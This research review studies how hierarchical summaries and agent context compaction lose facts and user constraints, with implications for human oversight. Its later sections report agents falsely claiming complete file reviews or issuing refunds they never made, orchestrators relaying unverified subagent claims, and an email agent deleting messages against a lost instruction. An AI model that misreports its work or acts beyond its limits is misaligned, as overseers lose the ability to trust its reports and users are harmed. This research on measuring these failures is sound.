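Wu and colleagues also tested how well a separate model could answer questions about a book from its summaries. They used NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely their wording matches the correct answers. The score was 21.0 with the next-to-top summaries joined together and 18.5 with the top summary alone.

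The last merge therefore lowered the score by about an eighth. Merging errors may not be the reason, because the joined summaries are longer and can answer more questions. On another set of books they averaged 719 tokens, nearly twice the 384-token limit for the top summary. In either case, an overseer with a few extra minutes should skip the last merge and read the joined summaries.

These questions were also a fairly lenient test of the summaries. The question writers worked from Wikipedia plot summaries, so they asked about events that someone had already thought worth including in a summary. Questions about small details would probably show larger losses.

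In a smaller trial, the team gave every summarizer in the tree the question and told it to answer from its passage if it could, and otherwise to summarize whatever was relevant. The top summary then contained the correct answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the summarizers were not given the question. Another eight questions could be partly answered or worked out from the top summary, compared with 12 when the summarizers were not given the question.

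The sample was small, the team did its own grading, and some of the texts in the collection seemed to belong to different books than the questions. A threefold difference is still large, and information theory predicts a difference in this direction when the summarizer knows what the reader will ask. Summarizing with the question in view takes a lot of computation, because every new question requires running the whole tree again. Even with the question supplied at every step, 63 of the 100 answers did not reach the top-level summary.

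### Merging compared with running updates

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared trees with chains by having GPT-4 summarize 100 recently published books both ways. Four proofreaders read the summaries without the books and marked everything that confused them, such as a character who appears without an introduction. They marked 840 problems in the chain summaries and 353 in the tree summaries.

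Trees had fewer problems of every type except contradictions, which affected about 1% of sentences in both designs. Trees probably had no advantage there because their branches can describe the same event differently, and the merge has to reconcile them.

Chang and colleagues then used GPT-4 as the marker so that they could test more models and passage lengths. Their score is the percentage of sentences without a coherence problem. The table below shows the results for Claude 2, a model that could take in long passages. The last column is calculated from the average book length of 190,000 tokens.

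| Tokens per passage | Tree | Chain | Rounds in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 | 93 |
| 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 3 |

The chain's disadvantage disappeared when it had only a few rounds. This suggests that repeated rewriting hurts chains more than updating itself does, although having fewer rounds also meant using longer passages, which gave the model more of the story at once.

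Coherence is a weak substitute for accuracy. The proofreaders could not tell whether a statement was true, so a coherent but entirely false summary would have earned a perfect score. They also preferred the chain summaries for level of detail in 83% of comparisons and the tree summaries in 11%, but nobody checked whether the additional detail was correct.

### How many claims are false

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) compared summaries with the books themselves. They hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 novels from 2023 and 2024. Five models summarized each novel with a summary tree, GPT-4 split the results into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged every claim.

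| Model | Tokens per passage | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Summaries with omissions that readers criticized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 65% |

The remaining claims were partly supported or impossible to verify. Only five of the 130 summaries consisted entirely of faithful claims.

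The experiment cannot separate the effect of model quality from the effect of the number of merges, because each model used a single passage length. The novels averaged 121,000 tokens, so most of them fit into one of Claude 3 Opus's passages, while GPT-4 had to combine about 60. Less merging could explain Claude 3 Opus's lead, but GPT-4 Turbo, which usually needed only one or two passages, was no more faithful than GPT-4.

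The results also don't show where in the tree the errors began. Suppose GPT-4's summaries went through three levels. An error rate of 8% at each level would leave about 78% of claims faithful, and so would an error rate of 22% at level 1 followed by perfect merging. Removing a level could help an overseer a lot in the first case, but in the second it would help only if it also improved the level 1 summaries.

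For two books, Claude 3 Opus refused to merge the summaries because extra pages at the front and back, such as author biographies, had contaminated them and they no longer formed a logical story. For oversight, a visible failure like this is better than a fluent merge, because people then know where to look.

Losses also depended on where the material appeared in the book. At least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasized the end of the book at the expense of the beginning, while the OpenAI model tended to concentrate on earlier material. An overseer who knows a system's bias can direct spot checks to the part of the record that its summaries underrepresent.

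Kim and colleagues also tried to automate the checking. Their best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its window, reached an F1 score of only 0.58 on unfaithful claims. F1 combines the share of unfaithful claims that the checker caught with the share of the claims it flagged that were actually unfaithful. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with only the quotations that human readers had cited than with the full text. About half of the unfaithful claims took indirect reasoning to refute, so no single sentence contradicted them. A checker can verify an isolated fact by tracing it to its source, but it may need most of the record to verify a claim about someone's motives or a relationship.

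### Returning source text during merging

If merges go wrong because the summarizer lacks the source text, one remedy is to include some of that text in its input. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested this on 194 books and 151 sets of US court documents, all longer than 100,000 tokens. The experiments used two sizes of Llama 3.1, an openly available model with a context window of 128,000 tokens, and split the documents into chunks of 8,000 tokens.

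Each level in Ou and Lapata's system passes up a summary and short extracts from the source. In one version, the next summarizer receives both and is told to base the content on the summaries and use the extracts only for proofreading. In another version, the extracts replace the summaries. They tried three ways to choose the extracts: a model trained to pick out important sentences, a search for passages that resemble the summary, and citations that the summarizer supplies.

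They checked the results by hand for one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*. They split each of the larger Llama model's summaries into claims and compared these with the book. A claim counted as correct only if the book supported every part of it.

With plain merging, 59.1% of the claims were correct. A single pass over the book, with the text cut off to fit the context window, gave 60.0%. Merging with extracts alongside the summaries gave 72.7%, and merging with extracts alone gave 48.8%. The trained sentence picker chose the extracts in both cases.

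These percentages are based on few claims. Plain merging produced 26 correct claims out of 44, and merging with extracts produced 24 out of 33. The extracts halved the number of bad claims, from 18 to nine, without adding any correct ones. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in five.

The share of correct claims also does not measure what a summary leaves out. According to a professional summary of the novel, one of the chief's own officers shot him and was working with the criminals. The plain merge includes this, but the merge with extracts, which had the best score, never mentions the officer. The single-pass summary names the wrong man as the shooter, and Ou and Lapata marked that claim as correct, which is probably a mistake. The plain merge omits that the heroine came to town to look for a stolen car, but an insider's attack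 on the person in charge would matter most to an overseer.

The summary built from extracts alone states that the police chief "posed a significant threat to women everywhere", presumably because the model took a joke from the novel literally. Its last paragraph lists him with the main criminal as a danger to the community. This is the same kind of error as the marriage proposal, even though the summarizer was reading the author's own words, which shows that a quotation without its context can mislead as badly as a summary.

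### Where the automatic metrics disagree

One novel is not enough to show which method is best, so Ou and Lapata also scored all the summaries automatically. SummaC and AlignScore use language models to estimate how well the source text supports a summary. PRISMA compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary of the same document. The table shows the larger Llama model's scores on all 194 books, next to the hand-check results.

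| Method | Correct claims in one book | SummaC | AlignScore | PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, extracts alongside summaries | 72.7% | 37.6 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Merging with citations, no extracts | 60.0% | 38.4 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Single truncated pass | 60.0% | 38.4 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 59.1% | 39.1 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Merging, extracts instead of summaries | 48.8% | 41.6 | 59.7 | 23.5 |

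Of the five methods, the one that did worst in the hand check gets the highest score from both SummaC and AlignScore. SummaC also ranks the hand check's best method last, while PRISMA ranks the best method first and the worst last. SummaC and AlignScore probably favor the worst method because summaries made from extracts stay close to the source's wording, which both metrics reward even when the content is trivial or misunderstood. Tuning a summary tree on SummaC alone would produce summaries full of casual dialogue and scenery, which is what Ou and Lapata found when they read the extract-only summaries.

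PRISMA's two components are precision, the share of a summary's facts that the expert's summary supports, and recall, the share of the expert's facts that appear in the summary. On books, adding extracts raised the larger model's recall from 32.7% to 37.9% but lowered its precision from 59.4% to 57.2%. On court documents, recall rose by about two points and precision barely changed. These results suggest that extracts help summaries cover more of the expert's facts, which is not the benefit the method was designed for.

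Across hundreds of documents, extracts helped summaries cover more of the important facts. Only the one hand-checked novel suggests that they also reduce false claims. But PRISMA's precision is a rough measure of accuracy, because a true fact that the expert chose to leave out counts against the summary.

The better coverage is a little surprising, since the instructions limited the extracts to proofreading. Ou and Lapata suggest that the extracts influence which events the summarizer treats as important. They also explain that extracts fail on their own because a passage of source text describes one event in many words, while a summary of the same length can mention several. When the smaller Llama model merged 32,000 tokens of extracts at a time instead of 8,000, its PRISMA score on books rose from 23.3 to 27.9. It scored 38.4 with extracts and summaries together.

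In their system, each level chooses its extracts from those that the level below passed up, so a passage that level 1 does not select can't reach any higher level. This limits the system's use for oversight, because the extracts can correct a misstatement about an event that someone already noticed but can't reveal an event that nobody noticed. Finding such an event would require searching the full record at the upper levels, which would take much more work.

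Plain merging also beat the single pass on PRISMA, by 42.2 to 35.2 on books and 48.2 to 41.5 on court documents. Truncation explains part of the gap, because the average document was longer than the model's window. Still, avoiding layers doesn't help if the single pass cuts off the end of the record or handles the full text poorly.

### Error rates for separate levels

None of these experiments counted the errors that each level added. Wu and colleagues had labelers rate summaries at every level, but only by comparing each summary with the text it was written from. The other researchers scored final summaries.

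The recall figures allow a rough estimate of how many facts survive each level of summary. With plain merging by the larger Llama model, 32.7% of the experts' facts about books appeared in the final summary. An average book had 17 chunks, which probably meant two or three levels. Two levels would imply an average survival rate of 57% per level, and three would imply 69%. The experts considered these facts important enough for a summary of about 900 words, so minor details presumably survived less often. We can't tell from this estimate whether most of the facts were lost in the first reading or in the merges.

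Anyone who keeps the intermediate summaries could separate the two by counting how many of the experts' facts remain at each level.

All of the accuracy figures also come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Test designs have changed slowly. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), which tests summaries of particular aspects of a book, still uses merging and running updates and gives 2,048 tokens as an example chunk size. Newer models probably lose fewer facts per level than Llama 3.1 did, but these experiments don't measure how many fewer.

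## Experiments with summaries that are rewritten repeatedly

The book experiments went through only a few levels of summary. Longer chains show whether losses continue at the same pace. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, put short English texts through 100 rounds of translation. In each round, a language model translated the text into another language and back into English, and the next round started from the result.

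One text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. By round 50, the fine had become compensation and an explosion had been added. By round 100, the compensation went to a small car. A test that only searched for the number 50,000 would have counted it as preserved through all 100 rounds, even though it no longer referred to the car's value.

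The main tests used 450 texts of 100 to 200 words, from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. To measure accuracy, Mohamed and colleagues had another model split each translation into claims and calculate the share that the original text supports. This measures distortion but not omission, since a translation that left out half the facts but kept the rest accurate would still score 100%.

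With the better of the two models, accuracy on the news articles declined roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training.

The share of correct claims fell fastest in chains that passed through four other languages in each round, with a randomly chosen model at each step. Only 5.4% of claims were still correct after ten rounds, which is consistent with a quarter of the correct claims becoming false in each round. At that rate almost none would have been correct after 100 rounds, but 4% still were, so nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds. The remaining claims may have been too vague to become false.

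In smaller tests with 30 news articles, a lower temperature and a stricter prompt slowed the decline. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. With the temperature near zero and French as the other language, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it was still falling at the end. A prompt with strict instructions not to add, omit or change any detail preserved more than a bare request for a translation.

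Translation is only partly like summarizing. A translator can and should keep everything, but even a perfect summarizer has to discard most of its input. A translation chain also receives no new material, so with little randomness it can settle on a text that translates back into itself. This is probably why accuracy stopped falling at low temperatures. A summary chain can't settle this way because every round adds new events that compete for space. The closest parallel to a translation chain is the part of a running summary that the writer tries to carry over unchanged. A low temperature and a strict prompt might protect that part.

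The effect also occurs without translation. When the models repeatedly rephrased 30 English news articles, accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling after 100 rounds. All these models were small, and current ones would probably make fewer errors per round.

### Context compaction step by step

The software that runs an agent counts the tokens in the agent's context after each turn. When the count reaches a limit, often 90% to 95% of the context window, the software asks a model, usually the agent's own, to summarize the work so far. It then replaces the history with a new context containing the system prompt (the software's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. When the count reaches the limit again, the next summary covers the previous summary and everything the agent has done since.

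This is a summary chain, except that the agent acts on each summary before it writes the next one. The user's first message usually disappears with the rest of the history, so a rule in that message stays in force only if the summary restates it.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Jeanne Salle and colleagues tracked three such rules through repeated compaction. They used OpenCode, an openly available program for running coding agents. When OpenCode compacts a conversation, it prompts the model to summarize finished work, current work, files, next steps and technical decisions, along with user requests, constraints and preferences that should persist. The losses they found therefore happened even though the model had been instructed to keep the rules.

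### Three rules against cheating

The rules came from ProgramBench, a test in which an agent receives a program it can run but not read and has to write source code that behaves the same way. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, use the internet, or wrap the original instead of writing its own implementation. Claude Sonnet 5 read each summary and recorded which of these rules the summary still included.

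One of the researchers labeled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model counted a rule as present and the researcher did not, so the true losses are probably a little larger than reported.

An average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, 2.41 after the fifteenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The differences between models were at least as large. The last column of the table gives the average number of compactions per run across all the study's benchmarks, with a limit of 160,000 tokens.

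| Model | Rules missing per summary | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three | Compactions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% | 28 |

Task scores showed little sign of these losses. Salle and colleagues varied the limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on ProgramBench and on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce machine learning research. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest limit and two at the highest. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more. Results on a third benchmark were too variable to interpret.

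Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agent's code and notes remaining on disk, where it can reread them after a compaction. The rules were only in the discarded message, so the agent could not look them up again.

It is less clear whether agents then break the missing rules more often. Between one compaction and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the summary had dropped (23 of 3,940 cases) and 0.3% of those it had kept (3 of 1,040). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, but in ten of them it did so before the first compaction, so a dropped rule cannot explain those ten.

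When Salle and colleagues scored every rule-breaking run as zero, the average score fell as the number of compactions rose, from 0.03 below the task's average with no compactions to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. But runs with many compactions are also long, which gives the agent more time to break a rule.

A rule lost in compaction matters to an overseer even if the agent happens to obey it. If the agent writes its session report from the compacted context, it can't say whether it complied with that rule.

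### The constant-rate model fails

The first compaction kept 69% of the three rules. Later compactions lost far less than they would have if each had also kept 69% of what it received.

| Compaction | Rules missing, of three | Rules remaining | Prediction at a constant 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10 | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15 | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 2.65 | 12% | 0.002% |

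To get from 69% to 36% in nine further compactions, the summaries would have to keep about 93% of the remaining rules each time.

One explanation is unequal survival, which makes later rounds look more reliable than earlier ones. Conditions differed widely in the table of models, where Claude Opus 4.6's summaries contained 83% of the rules on average and GPT-5.3-Codex's only 9%.

Another possible explanation is that the first compaction is harder than the rest. The summarizer has to pick out three sentences at the start of hundreds of thousands of tokens of work. Once the rules are in a short summary, they are easier to find and copy. In that case the survival rate itself rises after the first round, even for a single rule and a single model. The same would apply to level 1 of a summary tree.

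The averages also reflect a changing mix of models, because models that compact often produce most of the late summaries. These models also omit the most rules. Suppose half of the first summaries came from Claude Opus 4.6 and half from GPT-5.3-Codex, and each model always omitted its own average number of rules. The overall average would start at 1.62 and rise to 2.73 once only GPT-5.3-Codex was still running, even though neither model's summaries had become worse. The changing mix probably explains part of the reported growth from 0.92 to 2.65. The 2.65 figure is also the least certain, since few runs went past the 28th compaction.

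The changing mix of models does not explain why the constant-rate prediction of 3% was too low. If Claude Opus 4.6 had supplied as large a share of the tenth summaries as of the first, more than 36% of the rules would probably have remained, and the prediction would have been even further off. Finding out what survives ten compactions requires measuring it after ten, separately for each model.

### Instructions from real users

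ProgramBench gives its rules once and nobody intervenes afterward, so Salle and colleagues also studied 44 sessions in which a person directed the work. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between people and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked the next summary for each one. The summaries preserved 81% of the constraints.

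Losses varied widely by type. The summaries lost 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36% of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 37% of scope exclusions, such as an order to leave a certain file alone. The samples are small (14 of 39 process instructions were missing, for example). A second model that repeated the check judged more strictly and put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but feature requirements were still lost least often.

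An agent can often work out a forgotten feature from the code it has already written, but the code doesn't show that the user wanted a certain file left alone. Summaries lose this kind of instruction most often, and an overseer needs it to check whether the agent stayed within its limits.

Each of these figures covers one compaction. If the same rates applied four times in a row, 77% of feature requirements would remain but only 16% of scope exclusions. The 16% estimate may be too low, since the ProgramBench rules disappeared more slowly after the first round.

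### Why another test found 17%

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report much heavier losses. They inserted side constraints into long conversations. These are instructions that limit how a system carries out a task without changing its goal, such as an order not to delete any emails until the user confirms. On average, the compaction methods they evaluated kept 17% of these constraints.

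In the first experiment, a user asked an email agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete from an inbox but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, the user sent only a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the other 25 (8%).

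The 100 trials combined 20 random starting points with five versions of the follow-up message, so they were not independent. Even so, the link between a lost instruction and a forbidden action is much clearer here than in ProgramBench. The summaries could also misstate the task. One described it as deleting promotional and spam emails, which the user had never asked for. Repeating the instruction does not correct this kind of error, which may be why the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated it right after the compaction.

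For the main test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into 50 conversations of about 100,000 tokens in each of three settings: chat, work with software tools, and long research tasks. Another model then checked whether the summary still contained the constraint.

Much of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from what the two studies counted. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which any useful summary of the work has to mention. Wang and colleagues excluded such requirements by definition. The fairer comparison is with SWE-chat's process instructions and scope exclusions, about 64% of which survived. The SWE-chat check was also lenient, counting a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it.

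The text around the constraint also differed. Wang and colleagues reached 100,000 tokens by joining separate conversations, an average of 128 in the chat setting, and put the constraint in the first message. A summarizer could reasonably drop an instruction from 127 conversations earlier as no longer applicable. This explains only part of the gap, because in a further test with 126 constraints that had been part of coding tasks from the start, no method kept more than 28.6%.

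The rest probably comes from the summarizers. The SWE-chat sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while most of the models Wang and colleagues tested were openly available, with up to 120 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-5.4-mini, whose retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Because retention can vary this much for a single model, neither 17% nor 81% is a general survival rate for instructions.

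Wang and colleagues also found that instructions near the end of the conversation usually survived more often than those at the start. An opening phrase that marked the instruction as important raised one summarizer's retention from 9% to 22%. The length of the conversation had the largest effect. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% with 10,000 tokens of input and fell as the input grew to 100,000.

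### Summaries that do not grow with their input

The summaries in that test stayed about the same length as the input grew tenfold. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) measured how summary length changes with input length in four openly available models. When the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary only tripled, from 981 tokens (48% of the input) to 3,015 (3%). A summary of the longer conversation therefore has to cover 48 times as much material, including any instructions, in about three times the space.

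Cim and colleagues' figures for gpt-oss-120b don't support their conclusion that models largely ignore requests for a longer or shorter summary. With 96,000 tokens of input, the model's summary was four to five times as long when it was asked for a very detailed summary as when it was asked for a concise one. But even the detailed summary was only about 4% of the input's length.

They also had each model summarize the same text ten times. With 4,000 tokens of input, the standard deviation of the summaries' length was 20% to 34% of the average. With 96,000 tokens it was 43% to 172%, and the summaries also differed more in content. Whether a particular item reaches the overseer may therefore vary from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence of what a system usually keeps.

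The proposed remedy is to divide the history into blocks, summarize each block separately with the earlier text available, and place the summaries one after another without merging them. Smaller blocks produced longer combined summaries, and a model could answer more questions correctly from them. Much of that gain presumably comes from the extra length. An agent can use the longer text, but a person with 15 minutes to read it would still need someone to merge the summaries.

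### Three rounds with less and less space

The amount of space may also explain why losses sped up in one experiment. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation. Each decision departed from a common default. For example, one set a limit of seven retries, where three would be normal. A model summarized the conversation, continued the work, and summarized again, for three rounds in all.

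The share of decisions that were still correct was 91% after one round, 62% after two, and 46% after three. The second round preserved only 68% of the decisions that were correct after the first, and the third preserved 74% of those that were correct after the second. At a constant rate of 91% per round, 75% would have remained correct after three rounds, so the constant-rate model underestimates the loss here, although it overestimated the loss in ProgramBench.

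The summaries probably became shorter with each round. Zahn and Chana give the total compression as 9 to 1, then 17 to 1, then 31 to 1. If those ratios refer to the original 23,000 characters, the summary shrank from about 2,600 characters to 740, or 37 characters for each of the 20 decisions. OpenCode's prompt set no fixed length. The results fit Colaco and Lahjouji's prediction that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions, but the cause may be the shorter summaries rather than the repetition. A test that holds the summary's length constant would be needed to separate the two.

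According to Zahn and Chana, the model replaced lost decisions with the usual defaults and gave no sign of doubt. It behaved differently in a separate test, where they asked it direct questions. After summarizing 2,000 facts about drugs in about 3,000 characters, it answered 40% of 20 questions correctly and said that it lacked the information for the other 60%. An overseer may therefore learn that a specific rule is gone by asking the agent about it, but may not learn this from only reading the agent's work.

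The 40% figure is hard to believe, because a summary that kept 40% of the facts would have had fewer than four characters for each. In another of Zahn and Chana's tests, the same model answered 25% of questions after twofold compression and none after compression of fivefold or more. They are also arguing for a storage system they designed, so their figures for the alternatives need independent confirmation.

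### Keeping constraints outside the summary

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy in which a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any side constraint to a separate list. The software attaches this list to every new summary, so the summarizer never rewrites it. In the three settings, the lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints.

To test whether a model would then act accordingly, they asked it questions with two possible answers, only one of which respected the constraint. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached. Telling the summarizer to look out for constraints helped less than the list did. In the chat setting, retention stayed below 40% with that instruction, compared with 90% for the list.

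The advantage of a separate list grows with the number of compactions. If the small model catches 94% of the constraints and the software copies the list unchanged, 94% remain after ten compactions. If summaries kept 94% of the constraints at each compaction, 54% would remain after ten.

The constraints in the experiment were explicit, and real users are often vaguer. A list that only grows would also keep instructions that the user has since withdrawn. The main limitation for oversight is that the small model reads only what the user writes. It would record an instruction not to delete tests, but would miss the line in the agent's log that shows a test was deleted. Someone could build a second list for such events, but would have to decide in advance which kinds to include.

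A simpler measure is to keep the user's first message in the context word for word. Salle and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of compaction methods in which the software did this, so the rules in the task prompt could not disappear. This measure uses few tokens but does not protect instructions the user gives later.

Saving the full history to a file is less promising. Salle and colleagues tried this, giving the file's location in each summary, and found no improvement in task scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no reason to search for it. The file would still be useful to an overseer, who needs the original record for spot checks.

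*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes adding a check after each compaction. A model compares the new summary with a protected list of constraints, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if a constraint is missing. Names and identifiers are easier to check because a program can look for exact matches without a model.

They also suggest that rewriting causes the loss of constraints, while shortening alone does not. Their evidence is that agents solved as many tasks when the software replaced old tool results with placeholders as when it summarized them. But the number of tasks solved is a poor measure of whether constraints survive, as ProgramBench showed, and both methods left the task prompt in place in this comparison. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that shortening alone can also remove constraints, because a method that kept only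 the five most recent turns, without rewriting anything, lost nearly every constraint from the start of the conversation.

### Claims that outlive their limits

Some agents also store notes for later sessions, and their software periodically merges these notes. Shah and Kathrotia describe authority collapse, a failure in which the merged note keeps a claim but drops the limits that the claim's source placed on its use. For example, "a web page says this supplier is approved" might become "this supplier is approved", and an agent might then pay an invoice that it should have referred to a person.

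The failure occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Shah and Kathrotia take this figure from a separate study and did not run the experiment themselves. The figure shows that the problem is widespread, but not how often a limit disappears in any one merge, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

This kind of distortion may spread easily in a summary tree. A merge is more likely to keep "the backup works" than "the agent was told that the backup works but did not test it", because the first is shorter and sounds more useful.

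Shah and Kathrotia report that the study eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions by labeling each stored note with how much authority its source had. A model has to assign the label when it writes the note, so a labeling mistake would make a doubtful claim look authoritative.

Labels are also awkward to combine. If a merged summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page is enough to mark the entire summary as untrusted. If one session in ten contains such a page, a summary of 20 sessions would be marked untrusted 88% of the time, and a summary of 400 sessions practically always, so the overseer would learn almost nothing from the label. Labeling each claim separately avoids this, but the labels take up some of the summary's 200 words, and every later summarizer has to copy them correctly.

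## Tests of what reports on agents' work leave out

Suppose a person asks an agent to check a payments service before release. The agent, acting as an orchestrator, divides the code among three subagents, each of which reads its share and reports back. The orchestrator then writes a one-page recommendation, which is all the person reads. The subagents' reports are level 1 and the recommendation is level 2.

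This resembles a small summary tree for a book, except that the subagent at the bottom describes its own work, whereas a model summarizing a chapter has no part in the events it describes. The subagent selects which of its shortcuts to report, and its training may have rewarded reports that looked successful to a grader.

If a subagent skips two slow tests and doesn't mention them, its report reads the same whatever the reason. The omission may be honest, because the subagent judged the tests irrelevant or because compaction removed them from its context. It may also come from a general bias toward good news, left over from training that rewarded apparent success. Or the subagent may have concealed the skipped tests deliberately so that nobody would object.

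The cause of an omission affects what an overseer can do about it. Honest omissions tend to differ between agents, so a second agent doing the same check may report what the first left out. A bias toward good news, like that of employees who keep bad news from their managers, pushes all the reports in the same direction, so agreement among 20 subagents is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An agent that is hiding something can omit what it expects nobody to check, so a survival rate measured on ordinary items no longer applies.

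### False reports of complete work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off. They put no pressure on the agents to hide anything. The files always fit in the model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as covered if even one line found only in that file reached the agent or one of its subagents.

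Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 reviews. In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the final report either claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. The table shows five of the models, with 100 reviews each.

| Model | Covered every file | Disclosed a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
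| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

When Claude Opus 5 missed a file, its report either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed a complete review, while Grok 4.6's reports usually didn't mention the gap. Such an omission is harder to catch than a false claim because the overseer has no statement to check against the log.

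Across all 12 models, agents disclosed no gaps in 988 reports, but 622 of those reports (63%) came from incomplete reviews. A report without a warning was therefore no reason to believe the agent had covered everything.

If we treat "this review was incomplete" as an item that the overseer needs, its survival rate at level 1 was about 20%. Three more levels that each keep 95% of what they receive would lower that only to 17%, so almost all of the loss happens at level 1, before any merging.

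The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. Some of that difference may be because the two groups had different mixes of models and tasks.

The test does not show how much of the problem is bias, because Smyth and colleagues counted only reports that overstated the work, not those that understated it. They do cite evidence that reinforcement learning can lead models to favor completing a task over honesty, which would explain their results.

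File reviews are also an unfavorable case, because reading every file is tedious and a partial review can look finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer service, where success depended on whether the agent changed the database correctly. Of 1,730 failed tasks, 36% ended with the agent claiming success, for example by announcing a refund it had never issued. Another 44% ended with an admission of failure or a handoff, and the rest were ambiguous. Because most of the 9,876 tasks succeeded, false claims of success occurred in only about 6% of all tasks. An overseer who believed every claim would be wrong far less often here than with the file reviews.

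False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome. Advani suggests that independent checks suppress false claims, but only the telecom tasks had such a check, so something else about them could explain the difference. The models tested, from the generation of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were older than those in the file reviews.

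Developers have found the same behavior in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misalignment. The share of all sessions that contained a false report can't be determined from that figure.

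### What orchestrators do with subagents' reports

An orchestrator could catch a false report by checking it against the subagent's log, but it may not do so. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

They ran another 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased coverage, as expected when several agents share the reading, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. An orchestrator that receives only reports may unknowingly pass on a subagent's false claim, so an honest orchestrator would not solve the problem.

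*BOAD* (2025), which divides software repairs among specialized subagents, had a similar weakness. In a minority of cases, the team failed where a single agent succeeded, because a subagent passed on a mistake and the orchestrator used it unchecked. Delegation made the result depend more on the subagents' reports, but it also reduced omissions in the work. When a bug needed changes in several places, a single agent often missed some of them, while the team had a subagent that searched the code thoroughly before anyone edited it.

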